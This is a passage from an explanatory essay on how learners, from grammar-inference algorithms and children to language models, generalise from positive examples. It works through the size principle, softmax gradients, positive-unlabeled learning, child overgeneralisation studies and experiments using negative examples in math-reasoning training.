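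The universal grammar has four equally likely options for each symbol, and the specific grammar has three. Each symbol in the sample therefore favours the specific grammar by 4 to 3. Over the 32 symbols in the ten correct strings, these odds multiply to about 9,955 to 1. That is enough to overcome the large initial advantage of the over-general universal grammar and leave the specific grammar about 39 times as probable. (Horning gives 44, because he rounds the logarithms.)

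Horning proved that this works in general. Suppose the examples are independent random draws from one of the grammars on an infinite list, and every grammar on the list has a prior probability above zero. Then the probability that the learner guesses anything but the best grammar approaches zero as the number of examples grows. The best grammar is the one with the highest prior among those that generate the same strings with the same probabilities as the source of the examples. The prior is needed to choose between these grammars because data can't distinguish them.

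The proof splits the infinite list of grammars in two. All but finitely many have such a small total prior probability that they can rarely mislead the learner. Each of the others predicts frequencies that differ from the true ones, and the difference eventually shows in the data. A badly chosen prior only delays learning. The draws don't have to be strictly independent, as long as the sample frequencies converge to the true values.

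The practical difficulty is the number of grammars to search. Horning counted between several hundred and a few thousand simple grammars no more complex than the one in his example. Only about 20 could produce the ten strings, but his procedure had to deal with every grammar in the set. For grammars two or three times as complex, the number rises to a million or a billion.

### How much the learner has to know about frequencies

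Gold's learner knows nothing about how often each string should appear, whereas Horning's knows the exact frequencies that each candidate implies.

Dana Angluin studied the cases between them in a 1988 technical report, *Identifying Languages from Stochastic Examples*. If the possible distributions come from a suitably computable list that the learner knows, random examples let it identify the target with probability one, even for classes that no learner can identify in Gold's setting. If the distribution can be anything, random examples give no such advantage. *Identification of Probabilities* similarly shows that, under mild computability restrictions, an algorithm can recover the exact distribution with probability one, and with it the set of acceptable sentences.

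*Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) describes a learner that can also manage with less, needing only to compute a minimum probability for each string in each candidate language. Suppose a learner knows that under the rule "even numbers", 2 would have at least a 2% chance of appearing in each draw. The chance of 228 draws without a 2 is then below 1%, so after that many the learner can reasonably drop the rule. Without the minimum, it can't tell how long to wait, because 2 might be extremely rare under the rule.

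In Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju's setting, a candidate is a set of strings without frequencies, so an over-general candidate isn't penalized when strings it includes are absent from the data. Their learner can still find the smallest of the best-covering candidates, with an error that falls almost exponentially as the sample grows, but only if at least one of those candidates has a tell-tale set that can appear in the data.

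### What one training step does to the other answers

A language model assigns a probability to everything it could write, and its training loss is lower when it concentrates that probability on the examples. On each multiple of 10, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the 50 even numbers has a loss of ln 50, or about 3.91, while one that spreads it evenly over the ten multiples of 10 has a loss of about 2.30. Over four examples, the gap adds up to about 6.44, or ln 625. Ordinary next-token training therefore already includes the size principle.

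Before a model chooses a token, it computes a score *z* for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The loss on an example whose correct next token is *y* is −log *p_y*, which equals −*z_y* plus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Training moves each score in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Differentiating with respect to the score of token *v* gives that direction:

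$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_v & \text{if } v = y \\ -p_v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The correct token gets an upward push equal to one minus its probability, and every other token gets a downward push equal to its own probability. To penalise a wrong token instead, training reverses the sign of the loss on that token, which reverses all the pushes.

Suppose there are three possible single-token answers: the right one, a near miss and another wrong answer. The table shows the pushes and the probabilities that result if training adds each push directly to the scores.

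| | Right answer | Near miss | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Push from a positive example | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.741 | 0.184 | 0.075 |
| Push from penalising the near miss | +0.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.808 | 0.110 | 0.082 |

Positive-only training does push wrong answers down. One penalty on the near miss has a larger effect than one positive example, but in reinforcement learning the penalty applies only when the model produces the near miss, which it does 30% of the time. The average push is therefore 0.3 × −0.7 = −0.21, which is weaker than the −0.3 from a positive example. The loss in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the same −0.21 because it uses a token's probability instead of its logarithm, which multiplies every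 push by the probability of the sampled token.

The two methods differ more in what they do to everything else. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a word problem in which the model's sampled solution continues with "7", although a correct solution might also continue with "2". Rewarding the "7" lowers the "2". A penalty, by contrast, raises all the tokens the model didn't choose, in proportion to the probabilities they already have. This preserves good alternatives, but it also means that a penalty contains no information about which alternative is right. If the near miss had a probability of 0.7, another wrong answer 0.299 and the right answer 0.001, penalising the near miss would mostly promote the other wrong answer. (Later experiments measure how well penalties work in practice.)

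### Contexts that training never visits

Each push in the table applies in one context, which is a particular prompt plus the part of the answer written so far. Positive-only training covers only the contexts in its examples. If every worked solution in the data is correct, training never shows the model what to write after a wrong step, and it doesn't push down any answers there. The model reaches such a context when it makes a mistake. Reinforcement learning does cover these contexts, because it trains on text the model generates.

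Training on one context does change the model's behaviour in others, since all contexts share the same parameters. That can help or hurt. In a simplified model, the score of token *v* in context *x* is the product **w**ᵥ · **h**(*x*), where **h**(*x*) is a list of numbers that represents the context and **w**ᵥ is a list of weights for the token. After a training step of size η on context *x*, the score of *v* in a different context *x′* changes by

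$$\Delta z_v(x') = \eta \,(\text{push on } v \text{ in } x)\;\mathbf{h}(x)\cdot\mathbf{h}(x')$$

The more alike the two representations are, the more of the push carries over.

Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3 as the capital of Australia. Training on an example with the answer "Canberra" lowers the score of "Sydney" by 0.3 in that context. The next example asks for the capital of New South Wales, which is Sydney. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 there, training raises its score by 0.4 in that context. If the overlap between the two contexts is 0.8 (where 1 means identical), the score of "Sydney" as the capital of Australia also rises by 0.32. After two correct examples, the score of this wrong answer is 0.02 higher than when it started.

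With both questions in the data, repeated training should eventually teach the model to tell them apart. But if only the question about New South Wales appears, no example lowers the probability of "Sydney" for Australia. A real network also changes its representations as it learns, so the formula gives only the direction of the effect. Still, it shows that a model can become more likely to make an error without being trained on an example of it.

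### Training copies frequencies, including the frequency of mistakes

So far every example has been correct. Suppose instead that the data contain 100 answers to the same question, of which 90 are right and 10 make the same mistake. Each mistaken answer pushes the mistake up by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's current probability for it, and each right answer pushes it down by *p*. The average push is

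$$0.1\,(1-p) - 0.9\,p = 0.1 - p$$

The average push on the mistake is positive while *p* is below 0.1 and negative while it is above, so training stops changing the mistake's probability when it reaches 10%, the mistake's share of the data. For any answer, the average push equals its frequency in the data minus its probability under the model. The loss is lowest when the two are equal for every answer, and any mismatch raises it by the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence. Horning derived the same optimum for his grammars, where the likelihood of a sample is highest when the probabilities equal the observed frequencies.

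More data of the same kind will not remove the mistake. If a hundred of a thousand answers contain it, the model still learns a rate of 10%, just more precisely. A model that makes the mistake less often than the demonstrators has a higher loss.

How much this matters depends on how the model chooses its answers. If it samples according to its probabilities, it makes the mistake one time in ten. If it always gives its most probable answer, it never makes the mistake, and so does better than the people it learned from. But if 60 of the 100 demonstrators make the same mistake, choosing the most probable answer raises the error rate from 60% to 100%.

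The frequencies also depend on context. Suppose half the answers come from careful writers who make a mistake 1% of the time and half from careless writers who make it 19% of the time. If the prompts give no clue about the writer, the best-fitting model makes the mistake 10% of the time. If the careless writers' prompts are full of spelling errors and the careful writers' prompts are clean, the best-fitting model makes it 19% of the time after a misspelled prompt and 1% after a clean one. A model that fits the data better will then make this mistake more often for users who can't spell, although spelling has nothing to do with the right answer.

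If the training data contain no mistakes, the optimal probability of a mistake is zero, at least in contexts the data cover. Training moves the probability toward zero more and more slowly, because the push on a wrong answer shrinks in proportion to its probability, from −0.3 at a probability of 0.3 to −0.003 at 0.003.

### When two rules fit the data equally well

The size principle can't help with the cow and the grass. "Grass means cow" and "a cow-shaped animal means cow" agree on every training picture, so they have the same loss. One rule covers many more possible pictures than the other, but this doesn't affect the loss, which includes the probability of the label given the picture and not the probability of the picture. The same is true of a language model during supervised fine-tuning, because only the answers count towards the loss, not the prompts. A rule that is too broad in what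 it lets the model write has a higher loss than a narrower rule that fits, but a rule that is too broad only in which prompts it treats alike can have a loss just as low.

Something other than the loss must then determine which pattern the model relies on, and one candidate is how easily training can pick up each pattern. For example, a simple classifier might add up two features, each multiplied by a weight. The grass feature is +3 when there is grass and −3 when there isn't. The cow-shape feature is +1 or −1 in the same way. In training, the two features always have the same sign. Both weights start at zero, and each update is proportional to the feature, so the weight on grass grows three times as fast. Since the grass feature is also three times as large, grass contributes nine times as much to the total as shape. For a cow on a beach, shape contributes +1 part and the missing grass contributes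 −9, so the classifier labels the image "not a cow".

More training on the same pictures won't change the balance between the two weights, because both keep growing in the same proportion. The updates also shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. In a network, a feature can be "easier" for reasons other than its size, such as needing fewer layers to compute, but the effect is similar.

Earlier training can also determine whether a model learns a spurious rule. If a pretrained model already recognises cows by shape and gives the right label a probability of 0.99, the push on that label is only 0.01, so fine-tuning does little to add a rule about grass. A bad rule can persist for the same reason. If the model already relies on grass, and grass predicts every label in the new data with a probability of 0.99, the new examples hardly change the model, however many there are and however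 correct their labels. This resembles the case of Horning's equivalent grammars, which only the prior could separate. In a neural network, the starting weights, architecture and training procedure together act as the prior.

### Learning from positive and unlabeled examples

Sometimes a learner has positive examples and also a large collection of unlabeled cases, some of which are positive. A hospital, for example, may have records of patients diagnosed with a disease, along with many other records that include people who have the disease without knowing it. Unlike positive examples alone, the unlabeled cases show what else the learner could have seen. If meadows are common in unlabeled photographs but never appear in those labeled "cow", their absence is some evidence that a meadow doesn't indicate a cow.

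Treating all the unlabeled patients as healthy would be wrong. In 2008 Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed how to correct for this. A patient has a diagnosis only if the patient has the disease, so for a patient with characteristics *x*,

$$P(\text{labeled} \mid x) = P(\text{positive} \mid x)\; P(\text{labeled} \mid \text{positive}, x)$$

Elkan and Noto assume that the last factor is the same for everybody. In other words, the labeled positives are a random sample of all the positives. If *c* stands for this constant, the relation becomes

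$$P(\text{labeled} \mid x) = c \; P(\text{positive} \mid x)$$

The learner trains an ordinary classifier to tell labeled cases from unlabeled ones and divides its output by *c*. Suppose a quarter of the people with the disease have a diagnosis, so *c* = 0.25. If the classifier gives a patient a score of 0.2, the probability that this patient has the disease is 0.2 / 0.25, or 80%. Treating the score itself as the probability of disease would give 20%.

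The learner has to estimate *c*, for example by averaging the classifier's scores over labeled patients held out of training. This works if those patients' characteristics leave no doubt that they have the disease. If the characteristics make the disease only 80% likely on average, the scores average 0.2 instead of 0.25, and the patient in the example appears certain to be ill. The data alone can't determine *c*. If no score exceeds 0.25, *c* might be 0.25, with some patients certain to be ill, or 0.5, with no patient more than 50% likely to be ill.

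Another approach builds the correction into the loss. Let π be the share of positives in the whole population, and suppose the unlabeled cases are a random sample of it. The learner can't measure its loss on true negatives, but it can measure the loss from calling every unlabeled case negative, and then subtract the part that the hidden positives contribute:

$$\text{loss on negatives} = \text{loss}_{U}(\text{"negative"}) - \pi \, \text{loss}_{P}(\text{"negative"})$$

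Here *U* stands for the unlabeled cases and *P* for the labeled positives, and the result is already weighted by the share of negatives. A large neural network can memorise the labeled positives, which makes the loss for calling them "negative" very large. Subtracting that loss can push the estimate below zero, although a true loss of this kind is never negative. A standard remedy is to stop the estimate at zero. This prevents one form of overfitting, but the method still needs a value for π and still relies on the labeled positives being typical.

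That last assumption often fails. Suppose doctors diagnose 50% of cases in the city and 10% in the countryside, or 25% overall. A city patient with a score of 0.2 then has a 40% chance of being ill, and a rural patient with a score of 0.05 has a 50% chance. Dividing both scores by 0.25 gives 80% and 20%, which puts the two patients in the wrong order. The classifier has picked up a spurious pattern, because living in a city predicts a diagnosis and the method treats it as a sign of the disease.

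Collecting more records in the same way would not reveal the error. The learner could divide each score by the right number if it had separate values of *c* for the city and the countryside. To find those values, somebody would have to test a random sample of patients in each place, including people without a diagnosis, and some results would be negative.

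## What language learning shows about recovery without correction

Children hear mostly correct sentences and generalize from them, sometimes too broadly. One three-year-old said "Don't giggle me", another said "I said her no", and a five-year-old wanted to "fill some salt into" a salt shaker. *Preemption versus Entrenchment* (Ambridge, Bidgood and colleagues, 2015) lists these among many recorded errors of the same kind. Children also say "goed" for "went". They eventually stop making these errors, even though no correct sentence contradicts a rule that allows "giggle me", just as no multiple of 10 contradicts the rule "even numbers".

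### How much correction children get

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon looked for correction in transcripts of three children talking with their parents. They found no difference in how often parents expressed approval or disapproval after grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, or in how well parents understood them. Parents mostly reacted to whether a sentence was true. One mother accepted "he a girl" as a description of herself, while a parent corrected a grammatical sentence about a television programme because it named the wrong day.

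Later researchers looked for subtler signals, such as parents asking a question slightly more often after an ungrammatical sentence. Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, considered whether a child could use such noisy feedback. Suppose a parent asks for clarification after 30% of ungrammatical sentences and 20% of grammatical ones. A question then multiplies the odds that the sentence is ungrammatical by only 1.5, and a reply without a question multiplies them by 7/8. A child who started from even odds would have to say the same ungrammatical sentence roughly a hundred times, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 against it. Marcus's own estimate is at least 85 verbatim repetitions. A child could get there faster by pooling the replies to every sentence that contains "goed", but would then have to guess which part of each sentence prompted the question.

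Marcus adds that no type of feedback reaches all children at all ages for all types of error. Some of the apparent feedback may also result from how researchers classify replies. Since parents nearly always speak grammatically, they will repeat a child's exact words more often when those words were grammatical, and such a repetition only gives the child another positive example.

Reformulation is a stronger candidate, as when a child says "we breaked it" and the parent answers "yes, we broke it". Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark reported in 2003 that children sometimes take up the corrected form in their next sentence. The parent's sentence is a positive example, but it comes straight after the error and has the same meaning, so the child can compare the two. Ambridge and colleagues accept that children make some use of corrective feedback but doubt that it solves the whole problem.

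Marcus concludes that children need internal mechanisms to unlearn their errors. Such a mechanism could be an innate grammar, but it could also be a general ability to notice what people never say.

### How often children say "goed"

In 1992 Marcus, Steven Pinker and several colleagues counted 11,521 past-tense forms of irregular verbs in the recorded speech of 83 children. The median child gave the verb a regular ending, as in "goed", 2.5% of the time. Children typically used irregular forms correctly for a while before their first such error, then made occasional errors into their school years. The more often parents used an irregular form, the less often their child got it wrong.

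A child who sometimes says "goed" but nearly always says "went" hasn't replaced "went" with "goed". The researchers propose that the child knows an irregular form blocks the regular ending, but sometimes fails to remember the irregular form and falls back on the general rule. Hearing "went" more often strengthens the memory, so correct examples can fix the error without any negative ones. This requires the child to assume already that one form blocks the other. Low average error rates can also hide a short period in which a child gets a particular verb wrong most of the time. And the explanation doesn't extend easily to errors like "Don't giggle me", where the child has no irregular form to remember.

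### Four explanations of why the errors stop

Children may never consider most of the wrong rules. According to Brian MacWhinney, many researchers believe that the examples children hear are too incomplete to determine a grammar, and that innate constraints must supply the rest. Such constraints could explain why children never make certain errors. They can't fully explain why children drop the errors they do make, and some restrictions differ between languages. For example, "have" has no passive in English (we can't say "a new car is had by John") but does have one in Kinyarwanda (Leong and Linzen, 2024, *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*). Pinker proposed that children sort verbs into classes by meaning, so that "laugh" and "giggle" obey the same restrictions. A child would still need evidence about which classes a particular language restricts.

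In pre-emption, hearing one form stops children from using another with the same meaning. "Went" blocks "goed", and "Daddy made the baby giggle" blocks "Daddy giggled the baby". "The baby giggled" doesn't block it, because it doesn't mean that somebody caused the giggling. If pre-emption is right, an error should sound worse the more often people use its closest alternative. But some errors have no single alternative. *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?* discusses "unsqueeze", where an adult might say "loosen", "release" or "let go", none of which means quite the same thing.

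Entrenchment means that every use of a verb counts against the patterns in which it never appears, so "The baby giggled" is evidence against "Daddy giggled the baby". Adults use "laugh" more often than "giggle", so entrenchment predicts that "Bart laughed the girl" will sound worse than "Bart giggled the girl".

Children might also estimate how often a form should have appeared if it were acceptable, which is the reasoning behind the size principle. If a tenth of a verb's uses are normally passive, the chance of hearing no passives is 59% in five uses but about 0.003% in a hundred. This could explain why English speakers accept "the editor was defenestrated by the writer", where the verb is rare, but reject "one hour was lasted by the meeting", where it is common, though they may never have heard either verb in the passive.

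A learner doesn't have to reason this way explicitly. Ambridge and colleagues point out that when a neural network strengthens the link between "laugh" and the patterns in which it occurs, the word's links to other patterns weaken. Next-token training has a similar effect.

Ramscar (2013) tested a less obvious prediction of the idea that children learn when a form they expect does not appear. A child who says "mouses" expects to hear it, but adults never say it. In his model, practice with regular plurals such as "rats" increases the "mouses" error early in learning and reduces it later. Children showed the same pattern. After such practice, four-year-olds made more errors and six-year-olds made fewer. Correct examples of one word can therefore strengthen or weaken a wrong rule about another, depending on what the child has already learned.

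### Pre-emption against entrenchment

Entrenchment and pre-emption are hard to separate in everyday speech because every pre-empting sentence also counts towards entrenchment, and verbs that are common overall tend to be common in the pre-empting pattern. In two earlier studies that Ambridge and colleagues cite, the correlations between these two frequencies were 0.7 and 0.9.

Ambridge and colleagues asked 72 children aged five to six, 72 aged nine to ten and 72 young adults to rate sentences such as "Daddy giggled the baby" on a five-point scale. The sentences covered several types of error and paired common verbs with rarer ones of similar meaning. The two older groups rated errors worse when the verb was more frequent, as entrenchment predicts. The frequency of the closest alternative had no detectable effect. This may be partly because some alternatives are very rare. In their counts,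 sentences like "Daddy made the baby giggle" made up only 0.4% of the speech addressed to children.

Samara and colleagues (2023), in *Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment*, found the opposite. In five experiments, they taught adults and children small artificial languages that provided evidence for a restriction through either preemption or entrenchment, but not both. After preemption training, people rated unheard combinations less acceptable with restricted words than with completely new words. After entrenchment training, they showed no such difference, and three of the five experiments gave positive evidence of no difference.

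Researchers can separate the two kinds of evidence in an artificial language, so these experiments strongly support the claim that people use pre-emption. They are weaker evidence against entrenchment, which might require far more exposure than an experiment can provide. Ambridge and colleagues studied words that people had heard for years, but common verbs may differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency.

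The type of error also seems to matter. Ambridge and colleagues report that pre-emption works well for errors within words, such as "unclose", where "open" is an obvious competitor. *Children Use Statistics and Semantics in the Retreat from Overgeneralization* argues that a complete explanation needs pre-emption, entrenchment and verb meaning together. It describes an earlier study which found that five- and six-year-olds used meaning to judge "un-" verbs, but not the frequency evidence behind pre-emption or entrenchment.

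Learners can also extend a restriction from one verb to others. Perek and Goldberg (2017) taught people an artificial language in which one of six verbs appeared in only one construction, even when another construction would have suited the meaning better. People became more cautious about using both that verb and the others in new ways.

### Changing the passives that a model reads

Researchers can control every sentence a language model learns from, which they can't do for a child. In *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, Leong and Linzen (2023) found that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, rates passive sentences much as people do, and that verbs common in the active but rare in the passive sound worse in the passive. To test whether frequency causes this, they trained new models on altered text in a 2024 study.

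They first asked people to rate active and passive sentences on a hidden scale from 0 to 100. The "passive drop" is how much lower the passive version scores. It averaged 8.9 points for verbs such as "hit" and "push", and 61.9 for "last", "take" and "require" in sentences about duration. They then trained five small GPT-2-style models on 100 million words, roughly what an English speaker hears by adolescence. A model's score for a sentence is the logarithm of the probability it gives that sentence.

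Across the 28 verbs, the models' passive drops correlated with people's at 0.91. The correlation was 0.68 for a simpler model that predicts each word from the previous two, so the frequency of short word sequences explains part of the match. On 475 verbs from another study, the models' correlation with people's ratings was only 0.42, though those ratings were also less consistent.

In the removal experiment, Leong and Linzen made verbs such as "drop" as rare in the passive as "last", "cost" or "resemble". The original text contained "drop" in 3,279 active and 1,146 passive sentences. To match the ratio for "last", they kept 3,253 active sentences and 18 passive ones, then trained new models from scratch. They did this for all twelve pairings of four ordinary verbs with three that resist the passive.

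In every pairing, the passive drop of the altered verb rose by 2 to 4 points. If the logarithms are natural, this makes the passive about 7 to 55 times less probable relative to the active. The other verbs didn't change significantly. However, the altered verbs generally remained more acceptable in the passive than the verbs they were altered to resemble, so frequency can't be the only cue.

This is direct evidence that models can learn from missing sentences in next-token training, without any negative examples. It also shows that learning from absence can mislead a model. "The cup was dropped by a boy" is good English, and the models rated such sentences lower only because the researchers had deleted others like them.

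A replacement experiment tested whether verb meaning matters. One theory holds that a verb resists the passive when the action doesn't affect its object. For example, dropping a cup affects the cup, but a meeting that lasts an hour doesn't affect the hour. Leong and Linzen replaced "drop" with "last" in active sentences, so that in one sentence a pilot "lasted" a bomb into the water. They made similar changes for the other verb pairs, removed an equal number of the resistant verb's original active sentences, and added no passives.

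When the researchers changed 70% of a resistant verb's active sentences with an object, its passive drop fell by 2.53 points on average, compared with 0.16 for verbs they hadn't changed. The effect was consistent for "cost" and "resemble" but not for "last". Most uses of "last" have no object, as in "expect it to last", so the change affected only 9.1% of its total uses. The altered sentences were incorrect positive examples, and they made passive sentences more acceptable to the models even though the researchers hadn't added any.

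A third experiment added an invented verb to between 0 and 2,000 active sentences and never used it in the passive. The more often the verb appeared, the larger its passive drop became. Sentences with the verb also became more probable overall, so the wider gap between active and passive doesn't mean that the passive became less probable in absolute terms.

The theory about affected objects predicts a smaller passive drop for a verb that appears in sentences such as "the thief robbed the jewelry store", where the object is strongly affected. The models in this experiment showed a slightly larger drop instead (p = 0.049), yet Leong and Linzen also count the experiment as support for the theory.

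All these models started from random weights and saw the altered text throughout training. The experiments therefore show which restrictions a model learns from that text, but they don't test whether the same text would correct a model that had already learned the wrong rule.

### Constructions with few direct examples

The "poverty of the stimulus" argument holds that children learn some rules for which they hear almost no direct evidence, so part of the knowledge must be innate. The classic case is forming a question. To turn "The boy who is in the corner is smiling" into a question, a speaker moves the main clause's "is" to the front, which gives "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" The simpler rule "move the first *is*" would give the ungrammatical "Is the boy who in the corner is smiling?" Most everyday questions fit both rules, but the correct question here is a counterexample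 to the simpler one.

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, trained models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words of child-oriented text, including transcribed speech, subtitles and simple stories. They compared transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older type that reads text one token at a time, and 5-gram models, which predict each word from the four before it. They then tested whether each model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The pairs covered questions and three other phenomena:

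- **Islands** are phrases from which a speaker can't move a question word, which rules out "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- **Binding** determines what words such as "herself" refer to. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", it has to be the girl.
- ***Wanna* contraction** works in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

For the three smaller sizes, Yang and colleagues also made versions of the text without direct examples of the question and binding rules. The table gives the percentage of correct choices with 10 million words of this filtered text and with 100 million words of unfiltered text. Guessing would score 50%.

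| | Transformer, 10M | Transformer, 100M | LSTM, 10M | LSTM, 100M | 5-gram, 10M | 5-gram, 100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 81.5 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 58.3 | 63.9 |
| Questions | 55.7 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 45.1 | 60.7 | 57.5 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 73.1 | 49.8 | 75.9 | 45.3 | 43.4 |
| *Wanna* | 77.7 | 92.1 | 65.3 | 82.1 | 77.4 | 73.6 |

Transformers score above chance on all four phenomena with only 10 million words and no direct examples, as Yang and colleagues stress, but the 5-gram model does better on questions and almost as well on *wanna*, although it uses only four words of context. Scores slightly above chance may therefore come from common word sequences rather than grammatical rules. Yang and colleagues also state that LSTMs are consistently above chance from 50 million words onward, but on child-oriented text their question scores are below 50% at both 50 and 100 million.

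Some further failures don't show in the averages. With 100 million words, transformers were still at chance on questions such as "Will the man who the boy did see leave?", scoring 47.9% with "who" and 50.0% without it. They scored 91.1% on binding sentences like the example above, but only 55.1% when the subject contained another noun, as in "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself". On one type of island, where the question word would have to come out of a relative clause, accuracy stayed at 37% to 44% with filtered text and reached 65.4% with 100 million words.

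Putting the direct examples back made no consistent difference to what the models learned, even though these examples could refute the simpler rule. Transformers trained on 50 million words scored 53.8% on questions without the examples and 54.1% with them. The examples were also rare. The filter had removed 0.22% of sentences for this rule, and fewer than that were real counterexamples, because Yang and colleagues designed it to err on the side of removing too much.

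Children do better than the models. In earlier studies that Yang and colleagues cite, children formed such questions correctly 38% of the time between the ages of about three and four and a half, and 80% of the time over the following year or so. The children had to produce the questions themselves, while the models chose between two sentences, so their scores aren't directly comparable. By the age of five, a child has probably heard between 10 and 50 million words.

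If innate constraints explain the difference, building similar preferences into a model might help. Yang and colleagues tested three such preferences using 10 million words of training data: early training on nested brackets, attention guided by grammatical structure, and an initial focus on nearby words. Performance improved on general grammar tests, but none of them helped consistently with the four phenomena. Other constraints, or the same ones built in differently, might work better.

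### What children have that these models lack

A child connects sentences with people, objects and events. "Giggle" describes something the child has seen and done, whereas a model trained only on text has to infer the verb's meaning from the words around it. Leong and Linzen found that frequency affected their models more than meaning did, but they warn that the balance could differ in people.

Children also speak because they want something, and this affects which rules they try. Perek and Goldberg found that the need to express a message more precisely encourages people to use verbs in new ways, while pre-emption discourages this. A child who says "Don't giggle me" has found a short way to make a request, and the listener's reply gives evidence about that attempt. The models in these experiments predicted text that other people had written and never received replies to their own sentences.

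Models and people may learn differently even when they end up with similar judgements. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, trained small models on three collections of text that resembled children's input to varying degrees, and tracked when each model learned common words. They measured this in several ways, including how well a model recognises where a word does not belong. The order in which models learned the words did not correlate strongly with children's order on any of these measures.

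## Experiments that add negative examples to language-model training

Yoav Goldberg (2023) asked why developers also use reinforcement learning when they could train language models just by showing them good answers. Reinforcement learning is slower, costs more and gives only one score per answer. One of his explanations comes from learning theory. Whoever chooses the demonstrations can mislead the learner, deliberately or carelessly, by leaving out examples that would expose a wrong rule. A learner that produces its own answers and gets feedback on them is much harder to mislead, because a truthful teacher has to reject the wrong ones. If Goldberg is right, penalties can correct a wrong rule that demonstrations leave in place.

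His argument combines training on the model's own outputs with marking some of them wrong, so an experiment that does both can't show which one helps. It also assumes that the learner asks more useful questions than the person in the number game who tried only round numbers, and that the teacher is truthful, but automatic checks in mathematics training usually cover only the final answer.

Goldberg puts more weight on a different argument, about factual questions. If a demonstration gives a correct answer that the model doesn't know, training on it may teach the model to make up answers in general. In reinforcement learning, made-up answers are usually wrong and score badly. Later experiments have mostly tested the claim about penalties, usually on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer.

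### Correct answers that contain wrong steps

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared training on correct answers with several ways of using wrong ones. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and worked solutions in the style of two standard collections, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder, competition-style problems). They then fine-tuned two much smaller models, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B, on the solutions.

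The error rate fell slowly as the number of problems, *D*, increased. It was roughly proportional to *D*^−0.15 on GSM8K and *D*^−0.05 on MATH, so doubling the number of problems removes about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

The researchers next tried rejection fine-tuning. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem from a fine-tuned model, kept up to four different ones with the right final answer, and trained the original DeepSeek model on them. This worked as well as ordinary fine-tuning on twice as many problems. Even with only one solution per problem, training on the small model's own solutions beat training on those from GPT-4 and Gemini by more than one percentage point. Setlur and colleagues suggest that a model tends to memorise solutions unlike its own and generalises better from similar ones. Training on a model's own outputs can therefore help even without negative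 examples.

However, when the researchers fixed the number of problems at 8,000 or 16,000 and increased the number of correct solutions from 10,000 to 50,000, test error levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually rose. They attribute this to wrong or irrelevant steps, which a check of the final answer can't detect. One example is a solution to a problem about a briefcase that weighs 4 pounds empty and 16 pounds full. The solution gives the full weight as 12 pounds, which is actually the weight of the contents, so the remaining steps still lead to the right answer. Fine-tuning on this solution makes all its steps more likely, including the wrong one. It can also teach the model to associate the wrong step with the valid step that follows, which robotics researchers call causal confusion.

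To test this explanation, Setlur and colleagues collected steps that usually led the model to a wrong answer and inserted them at random into correct solutions. The step inserted into the briefcase solution contains the conclusion "Keven is 2 pounds". Every solution still ended with the right answer and would pass the check. The model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had written them, and often produced more steps of the inserted kind.

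The experiment shows that a model can learn bad steps from solutions that a checker accepts. It is weaker evidence about why the gains levelled off, because the researchers inserted more bad steps than rejection fine-tuning would normally let through. Training on tens of thousands of solutions to the same few thousand problems could also encourage memorisation, even if every step were right.

### Giving each step its own credit

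A check of the final answer gives every step in a solution the same mark. Setlur and colleagues instead score a step by how much it changes the model's chance of success. Let *Q*ᵢ be the probability that the model reaches the right answer if it continues the solution from the end of step *i*. The advantage of step *i* is

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

The researchers estimate these probabilities by having a model finish the solution several times from each point and counting how often it succeeds.

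One of the paper's examples is a word problem about how much more money Betty needs to buy a $100 wallet. She has half the price, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. The model's solution reaches the right answer, $5, but includes a pointless wrong step. The paper shows each step's advantage by shading, without printing the values, so the probabilities in this table are invented.

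| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing written yet | 0.70 | |
| The grandparents give 2 × 15 = 30 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| Betty receives 30 + 15 = 45 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| The total she needs is 100 × 2 = 200 | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| She needs 100 / 2 = 50 | 0.90 | +0.50 |
| She still needs 50 − 45 = 5 | 1.00 | +0.10 |

The step "100 × 2 = 200" has a low advantage because most attempts to continue from it would fail, though this solution happened to reach the correct answer. Rejection fine-tuning would make all five steps more likely, including the bad one.

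To train on wrong answers, Setlur and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs made up of a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻ to the same prompt *x*. It minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

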